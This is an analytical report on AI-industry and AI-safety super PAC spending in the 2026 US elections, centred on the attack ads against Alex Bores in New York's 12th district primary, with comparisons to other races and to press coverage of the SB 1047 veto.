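In its December advertisement, Think Big first criticized Bores's policy, charging that he "wants Albany bureaucrats regulating AI" and that his bill would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" and cost New York jobs, according to Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*, which quotes the Washington Post. Those objections would apply to the bill whoever had written it. Think Big then said that groups funded by the "convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried" were backing Bores, and asked whether that was who should shape AI safety for children.

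The advertisement's images went further than its words in attacking Bores's motives. *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) describes a shot of a New York Times story, with the phrase "proponents of effective altruism", about a fundraiser Bores had co-hosted for Governor Hochul. The advertisement then showed Bankman-Fried in an orange jumpsuit. Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, said he thought he had put him in it himself. But a viewer could easily have missed this attack. Gold's CNN report, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, followed an early look at the advertisement and described only its criticism of state-level regulation.

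In January, Think Big turned to immigration, saying Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Bores had worked at Palantir from 2014 to 2019. He says he never worked on the company's ICE contract and left because of it, though City & State notes that the controversy began well before his departure. His campaign sent cease-and-desist letters to Think Big and to the television stations.

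The Palantir advertisement attacked Bores's own record, so it counts as neither a policy attack nor a motive attack. Its first buy cost $326,000, compared with nearly $120,000 for the December advertisement. ICE raids and a fatal shooting by ICE agents in Minnesota were leading the news at the time, and Vlasto said the subject would be "potent" in a Democratic primary. Before the campaign began, Bores had predicted to a reporter that his opponents wouldn't fight him on AI, because polls showed that people wanted it regulated.

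The February social media ad publicized Palantir employees' donations to Bores. It relied on Manhattan Democrats' opinion of Palantir and had no connection with the groups behind the RAISE Act.

The March mailer was the campaign's purest attack on motive. BitcoinEthereumNews' *Sam Bankman Fried's past political cash gives AI PAC fuel*, a reprint of a CoinDesk article, quotes the mailer's main line, "Bankman-Fried's buddies are bankrolling Bores for Congress". Think Big also told voters that Bores had received more than $100,000 in support from Bankman-Fried, and CoinDesk confirmed the amounts in state election filings. At least 196 members of Congress had also received campaign support from Bankman-Fried or his fellow executives, but Bores was one of only two state-level candidates in New York helped by Bankman-Fried's political committee.

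The claim about past support was therefore well founded, but the one about the current campaign was much looser, because Bankman-Fried was in prison and "buddies" could mean almost anyone who had once been in the same donor circles.

In May, Think Big again raised Bores's work at Palantir, questioning his account of why he had left. By June it was running a television advertisement that called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests. The advertisement aired during a commercial break in the candidates' debate on 4 June, and three of the five advertisements in that break were about Bores (Izaguirre 2026, *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated*).

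This charge also had some basis. In the last quarter of 2025, Bores raised about $420,000 from donors tied to AI safety groups, many of which grew out of effective altruism, and another $364,000 from employees of the major AI companies. By early June, according to Transformer, Anthropic's employees had given him $186,000, more than any other company's staff. OpenAI's employees had given him $57,500, even though OpenAI's president was helping to pay for the advertisements against him.

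### How much of it mentioned effective altruists or doomers

Only the December advertisement is known to have used the phrase "effective altruism", which appeared briefly in a newspaper quotation. Journalists did not report the word "doomer" in any of the six advertisements.

Vlasto used both terms with reporters. He accused Bores in January of appeasing "doomer supporters", and told Politico that Bores belonged to a "'doomer' ecosystem". In a May statement quoted in *AI tried to bury this politician* (Nguyen, 2026), he said that Bores was "bought and sold" by Anthropic, its investors, "the Effective Altruist community" and a network of fringe technology groups. In the television version of the attack, as Izaguirre describes it, "bought and sold" referred only to corporate interests.

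Leading the Future seems to have used different language with political reporters than with voters, probably because it thought "effective altruist" would mean little to most people who received its ads.

The Bores campaign claimed that the super PAC had paid to test phrases such as "effective accelerationism" on Upper East Side Democrats, and had filled its mailers with quarrels from obscure parts of tech Twitter. No independent reporting has surfaced to support either claim. The campaign made them while mocking its opponents, and "effective accelerationism" would have been a strange phrase to use against Bores, because it refers to a movement that wants AI to develop faster. If Think Big did test such phrases, it mostly left them out of the advertisements that journalists saw.

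The six items are an incomplete record. By early June, Transformer's tracker linked to 11 federal filings by Think Big against Bores. At the debate, he also complained of "incessant" texts and mailers, which reporters see less often than television advertisements. The first buys for the December and January advertisements total about $446,000, under 6% of what Leading the Future eventually spent on the race. Nobody has published a breakdown of the rest by message, so the share spent on attacks on motives is unknown.

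### The polls and who paid for them

Bores's main rivals were Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member; Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy; and George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican known for attacking President Trump. Most of the polls that reached reporters came from someone with a stake in the race.

| Poll | Sponsor | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
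| March 2026 | Public First | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| March 2026 | Leading the Future | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |
| March 2026 | Conway's campaign | 11% | not given | 25% | not given |
| May 2026 | Emerson College | 2 points behind Lasher | first of the two | not given | not given |
| May 2026 | Conway's campaign | narrowly first | not given | not given | not given |
| May 2026 | A pro-Bores super PAC | narrowly first | not given | not given | not given |

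The March figures come from Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*. Public First wanted to show that nearly $2 million of attacks had failed, Leading the Future wanted to show that they had worked, and each network's poll supported its own case. Conway's campaign, which had less at stake in the argument over AI, also put Bores at 11%, so Leading the Future's lower figure is somewhat more believable.

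Conway's campaign paid for another poll in May, which *AI spending reshapes race to replace Jerry Nadler* (2026) reports alongside one from a pro-Bores group. The Conway campaign's two polls are the closest thing to a consistent series, and they show Bores moving from a distant second or worse to a narrow lead in about two months. Think Big had slowed its spending at the end of April and had only recently gone back on air. Groups supporting Bores were placing about $2 million of television advertising for May, and his own campaign placed its first advertisement on 11 May. His rise therefore came as advertising in support of him grew, after a long period when most advertising about him was hostile.

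Lasher's support rose even faster than Bores's. Between Public First's poll and the day of the vote, Lasher gained 20 points and Bores gained 15. Measured from Leading the Future's poll, Lasher gained 33 and Bores 24. Many voters had been undecided in March, so both men could gain a great deal without taking voters from each other. But Lasher's larger gain weakens the case that the attacks caused Bores's rise, because neither AI network was advertising for or against Lasher.

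### The result and the spending

Lasher won on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, the Associated Press had him at 39% and Bores at 35%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Schlossberg had 10.8% and Conway 6.1%. The certified result could differ slightly from these election-night figures.

Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores and that groups supporting him spent $19 million. The balance between the two sides changed considerably over the campaign. Committees report such spending to the Federal Election Commission.

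| Total spent by | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $1.95 million | $0.60 million |
| Early June 2026 | $4.17 million | $5.50 million |
| After the primary | about $8 million | about $19 million |

Published totals differ partly because much of the money was spent late. About half of the spending against Bores and around 70% of the spending for him came after early June, so articles written a few weeks before the vote give far smaller totals than those written a few days after it.

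The reports also differ in which groups they count. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counts only Public First's spending for Bores, roughly $13 million. Transformer's early June total included two other committees, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC. Wimbish (2026) reported in *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* that another group, the Guardrails Alliance, bought its first advertisements for Bores only five days before the vote.

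A super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg also spent $10 million to help Lasher, for reasons unrelated to AI. Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race* puts all super PAC spending on the race at $27 million. That equals the AI groups' total, so it appears to leave out the Bloomberg-backed group's spending.

### Whether the attacks cost Bores the seat

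The margin was small enough that the attacks could have changed the result. If every voter they put off had switched from Bores to Lasher, losing a little over two percentage points would have been enough to turn a win into a defeat for Bores. That would be a modest effect for $8 million of advertising in one district.

Lasher was also an easy choice for a Democrat who agreed with Think Big's criticism of Bores's donors but still wanted strict AI regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, and after winning he pledged to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores.

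Bores's rivals repeated the charge themselves. At the June debate, Lasher said Bores was telling voters "half the story" by talking about the company attacking him and leaving out Anthropic and a cryptocurrency billionaire, who were paying to elect him. Schlossberg said Bores's proposals were "a dream come true" for technology companies because they would give the companies too much control, in effect a charge of regulatory capture. Izaguirre does not report that either candidate mentioned effective altruists or doomers.

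But Lasher had good prospects without any of this. He had worked for Nadler, and Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg all endorsed him. He represented the West Side, which had more political weight than Bores's East Side. Prediction markets had him well ahead in March, when polls conflicted. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) describes a contest that often focused on Israel, in the district with the country's largest Jewish constituency. The leading candidates mostly agreed on Israel, but Lasher had called himself a lifelong Zionist and may have had an advantage with Jewish voters.

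If Think Big's advertising did defeat Bores, it may have been because of the Palantir advertisements rather than the attacks on his motives. The Palantir advertisements ran in a district where very few Democrats want to defend ICE, and Think Big evidently thought the subject worth returning to.

Leading the Future's election-night statement did not mention Bores by name, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. The group had promised to make an example of him, so it had good reason to claim credit for his defeat. It may have stayed quiet because it doubted that it deserved any, or because Lasher's victory gave it little to celebrate.

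### Whether they raised his profile

Bores was little known when the campaign began. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash carried him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Encode sided with Bores in the dispute, and Calvin cited no poll to support the claim.

Chris Coffey, a Democratic strategist, is a better source because he supported Lasher. In May he joked that he had sometimes wondered whether the anti-Bores group was "in cahoots with him", since Bores now had a national platform and was better known in the district than ever. Lis Smith, who ran Pete Buttigieg's presidential campaign, also told Nguyen that hardly anyone had known of Bores before the AI companies went after him, and called the attention "a gift". Izaguirre, reporting for the Associated Press, wrote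 that the spending seemed to have elevated Bores rather than damaged him.

The attention also brought him allies. Representative Pat Ryan became the first member of New York's congressional delegation to endorse him, partly because of the dispute over AI. Our Revolution, a progressive group that Senator Bernie Sanders founded, backed Bores despite disagreeing with him about military funding for Israel. Its director, Joseph Geevarghese, said Bores stood out for his willingness to challenge corporate power. Bores would have found that willingness harder to show without a wealthy opponent.

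*Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, posted in April 2026 by a supporter who was urging people to donate, raised its estimate of Bores's chance of winning from 20% in October to 30%, and attributed the increase partly to favourable coverage of the attacks. These estimates are one partisan's guesses, although prediction markets also gave Bores about a 30% chance at the time.

All this testimony suggests that the attacks helped Bores at least until May, but it describes a reaction to the people paying for them. Bores's supporters focused on those funders in their own advertising. One Public First advertisement said "right-wing billionaires" thought they could buy the seat, and in another pro-Bores advertisement a robotic voice introduced itself as the AI super PAC funded by Trump's megadonors. These advertisements also attacked their opponents' motives. In a Manhattan primary, "Trump's donors"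 was probably a more damaging description than "effective altruists". The backlash is therefore better evidence of the unpopularity of Leading the Future's funders than of how voters react to being told that a bill's supporters are doomers.

People mean different things when they say the attacks backfired. Dean Ball, whose 2024 essay had attacked the backers of SB 1047, was about to join OpenAI as head of strategic futures when the primary took place. He wrote afterwards that it wasn't "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future "should have put its weight behind Bores". Politico explains that he thought Lasher might harm the industry more, because Lasher wanted a moratorium on data centres and Bores did not.

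Ball's argument is about who won, while Calvin argues that the attacks gained Bores votes. If Calvin is right, Leading the Future unintentionally helped the candidate Ball thought less harmful, and its mistake was smaller than Ball supposed. Ball's criticism is strongest if the attacks hurt Bores. Both men describe a failure, but their arguments can't be combined as evidence that the attacks increased Bores's vote.

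Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, the trade group that had opposed SB 1047, dismissed talk of a backlash as spin by the losing side. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," he told Politico. The criticism reasonably applies to Brad Carson of Public First, who called the result a "tactical defeat" and a "strategic victory". But Kovacevich also told Rogelberg that it was too early to call either network's strategy a complete success or failure, and he doubted that AI was a top priority for voters.

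The April post argued that Leading the Future planned to scare legislators elsewhere by taking credit for a defeat that was already likely, whether or not the advertisements caused it. Monique Priestley, a Democrat in Vermont's House of Representatives, belongs to a group of about 20 state legislators who share information on technology bills. She said in March that they were watching the race. "It's terrifying," she said. "We're all pretty nervous." She said the pressure had made them want to help one another. She feared becoming the target of a campaign like the one against Bores, and did not single out attacks on anyone's motives.

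### Whether the money on each side cancelled out

Groups supporting Bores outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, but that does not show that the advertising helped him on balance, because there is no good reason to assume that praise and criticism were equally effective per dollar. The supporting groups also spent most of their money in the last three weeks, when voters had already seen months of advertising and another commercial probably changed fewer minds.

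Outside support for the two leading candidates was nearly equal once Bloomberg's money is counted. Leading the Future's $8 million against Bores and the $10 million for Lasher total $18 million, compared with about $19 million for Bores. Lasher had more endorsements from the party's leaders and won by four points. Together, these facts could explain the result even if the attacks had no large effect in either direction.

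The two sides' spending was also linked. Anthropic announced its $20 million donation to Public First in February, and Public First's committee began advertising for Bores within days. Each advertisement made him better known but also gave his opponents another reason to say that AI money was behind him. By May, groups supporting Bores had spent more than Think Big, as Think Big pointed out. When Lasher made the same argument in June, anyone who saw the commercials could see some truth in it. The money spent defending Bores may have strengthened the attack on his motives while weakening the other attacks.

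The attacks probably helped Bores early by making him the best-known advocate of AI rules in a crowded field. In June, when most of the money arrived and his rivals took up the complaint about his donors, the attacks could have helped or hurt him. Nothing in the race suggests that calling his backers effective altruists or doomers changed many votes, mainly because few voters are known to have heard those labels.

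### The poll that would have answered the question

A poll comparing voters who had seen the attacks with similar voters who hadn't would have done much to settle this. Those who had seen them would have supported Bores less if the attacks hurt him and more if they helped him. Testing whether the attacks and the favourable advertising cancelled out would have taken four groups: voters who saw only the attacks, only the favourable advertising, both, or neither. If the two had cancelled out, voters who saw both would have resembled those who saw neither, while the other two groups moved in opposite directions.

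The closest thing to such a poll is one by Bores's own campaign. According to Nguyen, it found that people who had "received negative information" about Bores were more willing to support him. The campaign has not published the figures or the questions, and the description is ambiguous. Campaign pollsters often read criticisms of a candidate aloud and then ask people again how they would vote. If this poll did that, it tested the attacks fairly directly, though in an artificial setting.

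If the pollsters instead asked people whether they had seen attacks on Bores, the result is much weaker evidence of the attacks' effect. Voters who remember political advertising tend to follow politics closely, and in this race they would also have read about who was paying for it. They had probably seen many advertisements for him too. They might have preferred Bores even if Think Big had spent nothing.

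A proper comparison would also have needed a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference in Bores's support at the usual standard of statistical significance, a researcher would have had to question about 2,200 voters in each group. Detecting a two-point difference, which could have decided the race, would have taken nearly 9,000 in each. Ordinary polls of House primaries question far fewer voters.

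Think Big was in the best position to measure the effect of a motive attack separately from the effects of its other messages. It chose which households received the Bankman-Fried mailer, so it could have left out some at random, sent others a mailer about Palantir or the RAISE Act, and then surveyed all of them. If it ran such a test, it has not published the results.

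## Other bill authors, and attacks on AI-industry money, in the 2026 midterms

Two other legislators who wrote state AI laws ran for Congress in 2026, and both won on 3 November. Scott Wiener will represent San Francisco in California's 11th district, and Manny Rutinel will represent Colorado's 8th, north of Denver. Public First helped both, according to NDTV Profit.

| | Scott Wiener | Manny Rutinel |
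|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Connie Chan, a fellow Democrat | Gabe Evans, the Republican incumbent |
| Early count | 55.5% to 44.5% | About 56% to 41% |
| Reported outside money | Another $3 million from Public First in October | Over $32 million from super PACs on all sides |
| Reported attacks | Support from technology leaders, his position on Israel | "Radical", opportunist |

### Wiener in San Francisco

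Zhou and Rivano Barros (2026) reported in *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes* that Chan, a progressive member of the city's Board of Supervisors, conceded the day after the election. Election officials had counted only about 57% of the vote by then, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*, and Chan expected the gap to narrow significantly. Both candidates were Democrats, so the national swing towards their party can't explain the result.

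Nancy Pelosi, who was retiring from the seat and had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, endorsed Chan in May. Wiener had the support of the state and local Democratic parties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). He also had money from Public First. *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026) describes the October sum as an addition to earlier support.

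Wiener's critics said in 2024 that he was too close to people who feared AI, but in 2026 some objected instead to his ties to people who made money from technology. Five days before the vote, the Phoenix Project, a local group that campaigns against billionaires' influence in the city, argued in *The Astroturf Network's Choice* that "local tech moguls" had supplied much of his money and that voters' dislike of them was keeping the race close. The Los Angeles Times also reports that some wealthy technology leaders backed him, which partly supports the charge. But he won by ten or eleven points in the early count.

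Issues unrelated to AI also mattered in the race. The Times of Israel's *Scott Wiener claims Pelosi's San Francisco seat in US midterms* describes Israel as a central topic and places Chan to Wiener's left.

Neither newspaper describes an attack on Wiener over effective altruism or AI safety, though someone may have made one in a leaflet or text message. Chan had little reason to make one, because a progressive with union support would gain nothing by complaining that Wiener's AI bills were too strict. The result therefore isn't evidence of how San Francisco Democrats would have reacted to such an attack, but it does show that the attacks of 2024 had not made Wiener unelectable in his own city.

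### Rutinel in Colorado

Rutinel, a former state representative, beat Evans by more than 32,000 votes on election night, according to KUNC's *Rutinel ousts Evans in decisive 8th District win* (2026). Evans had won the seat in 2024 by less than one percentage point. Miller and colleagues report that Rutinel made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign. The Colorado law he helped to write mainly concerns discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, so the label "doomer" would have fit him less well than it fit Wiener or Bores.

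His opponents attacked him on other grounds. Evans campaigned on border security, public safety and the cost of living (Denver7, *Democrat Manny Rutinel unseats Rep. Gabe Evans in Colorado's 8th Congressional District*). One television advertisement called Rutinel an opportunist (CBS News, *Colorado Democrat Manny Rutinel projected to unseat Republican Congressman Gabe Evans*). Elon Musk's America PAC ran a Facebook advertisement with a doctored picture of Rutinel holding a sign that said "Radical", next to Bernie Sanders and a hammer and sickle (Ecarma, 2026, *Disinformation, browbeating, and slop*). These attacks present him as a conventional left-winger. As with Wiener, the coverage does not mention effective altruism, though no one has published a full review of the advertising in either race.

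Leading the Future, which had spent $8 million against Bores, seems to have stayed out of the contest, even though an author of a state AI law was running in one of the closest districts in the country. Gage names three competitive general-election races that the network entered, and Colorado's 8th is not one of them.

### What the industry's advertisements said

Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026) finds that the AI networks' advertisements "often do not mention AI at all". The article is based on a review by Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, of more than 300 online video campaigns for and against midterm candidates. Leading the Future's money paid for one advertisement that praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", and for another that called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior".

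Public First's committees did the same, backing a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with opposite messages about President Trump. In June the Los Angeles Times found that both networks had "largely shied away" from advertisements that mentioned AI. One advertisement it quoted praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. The Texas Tribune (2026) counted at least seven congressional candidates in the state who had received more than $2.8 million in support from AI-linked super PACs, and noted that the committees' names did not reveal their link to the industry either.

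Leading the Future's non-profit arm, Build American AI, did run online advertisements about AI. They asked people to help the industry "beat China" and keep jobs at home, and had 10 to 12 million views by early March, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement*. The advertisements were meant to recruit supporters and did not discuss anyone's donors.

Most of the networks' money went into primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the spending using federal filings and independent race ratings. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on Bores's race, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Larger published totals put the two networks' combined spending at about $117 million, still far less than the more than $445 million Musk spent on the election.

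### Why so few advertisements attacked anyone's motives

Leading the Future attacked few candidates. When the network had spent $24.7 million, Citation Needed, which tracks the industry's political money, reported that about $8 million had gone to opposing Democrats, nothing to opposing Republicans, and the rest to supporting candidates. The network spent about the same amount against Bores, so he was probably the target of nearly all its negative advertising up to that point.

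The network's strategists knew more than anyone else about how the Bores advertisements had performed. If they had concluded that attacking his donors beat him, Wiener and Rutinel were obvious next targets for the same attack. The network could have afforded it, since Gage reports that it finished the campaign with more than $20 million unspent. Its restraint suggests that the strategists thought the motive message was weak, or at least not worth the cost.

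That drawback may have had little to do with whether the message persuaded people. Bores's supporters had shown that an advertisement about who funds a candidate invites people to ask who funded the advertisement. Sledge quotes observers who thought the networks had retreated because the public had turned against AI, and suggests that the Bores primary drove the industry "away from the limelight". The strategists could have believed that the attack worked in Manhattan and still decided not to repeat it.

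The lack of AI in the other advertisements is weaker evidence of what the two networks thought of motive attacks. NBC News notes that interest groups in other fields also campaign on whatever subject moves voters instead of the one they care about. Public First had no need to hide AI, because its position was popular, yet many of its advertisements left the subject out too. Both networks were apparently following ordinary campaign practice.

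The attack also applied to few people. Most candidates had never written an AI safety bill or taken money from donors who worry about AI, and a complaint about effective altruists would not have fit in an advertisement praising Gober.

The word "doomer" did appear in cheaper media than advertising. *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by Lorenz and Johnston, links the network to an X account called "Doomers are dumb", which began posting relentlessly about AI in October 2025, around the time Build American AI started campaigning publicly. Johnston runs the Midas Project, which OpenAI had subpoenaed, so he is not neutral. If the link is real, it fits the pattern of the Bores race, where the word is not known to have appeared in any advertisement.

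### The charge of being bought by AI companies

Critics of the industry also attacked motives, by claiming that a candidate was beholden to the AI companies. That accusation can be as accurate or as unfair as the one about effective altruists.

Two groups specialised in attacking AI-industry money. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that draws on AI-industry employees and teachers' unions, told TechCrunch that its goal was "to make AI money politically toxic". Tomorrow Together, led by the Democratic strategists Rob Flaherty and Karthik Ganapathy, spent against Republicans. Gage puts both in a faction that objects more to who controls AI than to the technology itself.

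People who attack AI money can rely on opinions that voters already hold. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, as NDTV Profit reports, and 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. Voters also went against data centres in 40 of the 41 local ballot measures she counted.

But the exit poll does not show that the attack changed votes. People who name a subject as a major factor may have chosen their candidate for other reasons, and someone worried about a nearby data centre may not care who funds a member of Congress. In July, before the general-election campaign, Axios judged in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

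Candidates backed by the industry's money also did not always agree with the industry. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and supported state AI rules that the network's funders opposed. McAdams, one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

### Eleven targets and eleven defeats

All ten people Gage lists as targets of the reverse attack lost, and nine of them were Republicans. Gage counts six targets for Tomorrow Together and five for Guardrails Alliance, with Senator Jon Husted of Ohio on both lists.

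The spending was modest and late. Curi (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, that Guardrails Alliance would spend $1.2 million on its first general-election advertisements, against the Republicans Aaron Flint and Jay Feely and the Democrat Jimmy Gomez. Leading the Future had backed all three. Less than two weeks before election day, Tomorrow Together announced $2.5 million in spending against Husted and Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*.

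Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so many of the nine Republicans would probably have lost anyway. Suppose each had an 80% chance of losing without the advertisements and the races were independent. All nine would then lose about 13% of the time, or 39% of the time if each had a 90% chance of losing. A national wave pushes races in the same direction, which makes nine losses more likely than either figure suggests. The result is therefore close to what we might see if the advertisements had no effect.

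It helps to look at Republicans whom neither group opposed.

| Republican candidates | Number | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Targets of Guardrails Alliance or Tomorrow Together | 9 | 9 |
| Senate candidates with support from pro-AI groups, not targeted, among those Gage and NDTV Profit name | 5 | 4, with one race undecided |
| Colorado's House incumbents, not targeted | 4 | 2, with a third trailing |
| Candidates backed by Public First, among those Gage names | 5 | 4 |

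The four Senate candidates who lost were Darline Graham in South Carolina, Susan Collins in Maine, Mike Rogers in Michigan and Ashley Hinson in Iowa. The fifth, Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith of Mississippi, was in a close race that had not yet been called, according to NDTV Profit. CPR News' *Hurd wins reelection for Colorado's 3rd Congressional District* (2026) reports that Evans and Jeff Crank lost in Colorado, Lauren Boebert trailed in a close race, and Jeff Hurd won by a little over 6,000 votes, down from almost 20,000 in 2024.

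These groups are not random samples, and Republicans in safe seats elsewhere still won. But the table shows that a Republican in a difficult seat could easily lose without being on either list. Even Republicans funded by the side that wanted stricter AI rules mostly lost, which suggests that voters were punishing the party rather than candidates' ties to the industry.

The Pennsylvania races are a closer comparison. Tomorrow Together opposed Representative Rob Bresnahan, who lost to Paige Cognetti. Neither group targeted the opponents of Bob Brooks and Bob Harvie, but Miller and colleagues report that they also won, and that all three Democrats campaigned on unease about data centres. That message may have helped all three, and nothing suggests that the extra advertising against Bresnahan decided his race.

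South Carolina looks like stronger evidence that the attack itself worked. Trump had won the state by 18 points, but Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". A super PAC linked to Leading the Future had spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million on Graham, depending on the estimate. But Miller and colleagues say this money arrived in the final weeks, as her seat looked increasingly vulnerable. Her weakness attracted the money, so the money can't have been its original cause. The nickname was also partly an objection to her policies, because voters could dislike data centres without caring who funded her.

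Gomez is the only target whose defeat the wave can't explain, because he is a Democrat who lost in Los Angeles to a democratic socialist, Angela Gonzales-Torres. The charge of taking AI money could have hurt him with left-wing voters, but there are other possible explanations, such as impatience with sitting Democrats. Wiener faced a similar charge and still beat a progressive opponent. These two races don't show whether the attack works among Democrats.

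A better test would compare the swing from 2024 to 2026 in the targeted districts with the swing in similar districts that weren't targeted. Evans's district moved about 16 points towards the Democrats without either group opposing him. If certified results show that the targets' districts moved by about the same amount, the advertisements probably had little effect. With so few targets, though, this test could detect only a large effect.

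### Leading the Future's two records

NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates the network backed won, while Gage says it lost every competitive general-election race it entered. Both can be true, because Gage's claim covers only competitive general-election races.

The larger count includes candidates whom the network helped in primaries and many who ran in safe seats. Two of the 48 races were still undecided, which leaves five defeats. These are probably the five losing candidates whom Gage and Curi name as supported by the network or its affiliate: Graham, Flint, Laurie Buckhout, Feely and Gomez. Gage's smaller count covers only Graham, Flint and Buckhout, because she classes their races as competitive and the network entered them for the general election.

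Whether Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, counts as a success depends on the definition. He won what Miller and colleagues call a hotly contested district, against a Republican backed by Public First. Leading the Future had spent over $300,000 on him during the primaries, so he is a success in the first record but is missing from the second.

Both records are weak evidence of whether the network's money changed results, because a group can have a high success rate by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. Public First's rate, ten out of 17, is lower than 41 out of 48 partly because it backed Republicans in three close races in a Democratic year. The records are even weaker evidence about motive attacks, since almost all of Leading the Future's advertising outside New York promoted its candidates.

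### The effect on donors

Attacks on AI money may have most clearly affected the donors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after the Bores primary, amid what NDTV Profit calls "massive pushback" from the company's employees. Curi says Guardrails Alliance played an important part in rallying technology workers. In mid-October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder and a leading opponent of SB 1047, said through a spokesman that he would not donate again.

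Both men acted before the general election, so they were not reacting to its results. Some of OpenAI's employees may have objected to the network's policies, or to its treatment of Bores, more than to AI money in politics. Still, $25 million is about 20 times what Guardrails Alliance set aside for its first general-election advertisements. The loss probably did not restrict Leading the Future much in 2026, given how much it left unspent, but it will have less to spend in the next campaign than it expected.

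## Who repeated the attacks: the press, the technology sector and the White House

Few voters outside Manhattan saw the advertisements against Bores, and journalists found the phrase "effective altruism" in only one of them. Other people who came across that phrase, or the word "doomer", probably saw it in the news or online. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is a convenient case for checking whether the news repeated the attacks, because it drew national coverage and came ten weeks after Pirate Wires first attacked the people behind the bill.

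### Fourteen reports of the veto

The count covers 14 news reports published within about a day of the veto on 29 September 2024. It includes one full-length report per outlet, the longer one if there were two, and excludes opinion columns and newsletters. A report counts as using a term if "effective altruism", "effective altruist" or "doomer" appears anywhere in it, including in a quotation.

Only one report used any of these terms, and none used "doomer". Politico's analysis, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, mentions effective altruism once, in its 13th paragraph. The reporters, White and Korte, use the term in their own voice to describe the Center for AI Policy, a non-profit that supported the bill but did not sponsor it. They also quote Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety, which did sponsor it, without attaching the label. The article does not mention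 that critics saw SB 1047 as an effective altruist project.

Reporters quoted many of the bill's opponents, but none of those opponents attacked the backers' motives or mentioned effective altruists. MPR News' *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley* (2024), an NPR report, and West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) both quote OpenAI's Jason Kwon warning that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. Meta's statement in The Verge's *California governor vetoes major AI safety bill* is about innovation, jobs and open-source development. Chamber of Progress released an AI-generated rock song asking Newsom to "veto the chains that hold us down", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*.

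The coverage focused more on the industry's motives. The Associated Press report *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*, carried by ABC News, describes the veto as another win for big technology companies that had spent a year lobbying. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quotes the campaign group Accountable Tech calling the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies". Brice (2024), in Fortune's *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, notes that Li's own AI start-up had raised $230 million. The Washington Post is not in the count, but *Newsom Intelligently Wields Veto Pen*, an American Spectator opinion piece welcoming the veto, complains that the Post portrayed it as "a major win for tech companies and venture capitalists".

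Elon Musk was the bill's most visible supporter in this coverage. CALÓ News, which republished a CalMatters report, lists him alongside the Screen Actors Guild, a large service workers' union and the National Organization for Women. Only three reports name the Center for AI Safety, and one of them, Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, describes it in a single clause as a group that had been warning about AI for the past year. Courthouse News' *California governor vetoes high-profile AI regulation bill* and the Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos ‘well-intentioned’ AI safety bill* (2024) mostly summarise what Newsom and Wiener said. SiliconANGLE's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom shoots down divisive AI safety bill SB 1047* (2024) closely follows the wording of Politico's first, shorter report, *Gavin Newsom vetoes sweeping AI safety bill, siding with Silicon Valley* (2024).

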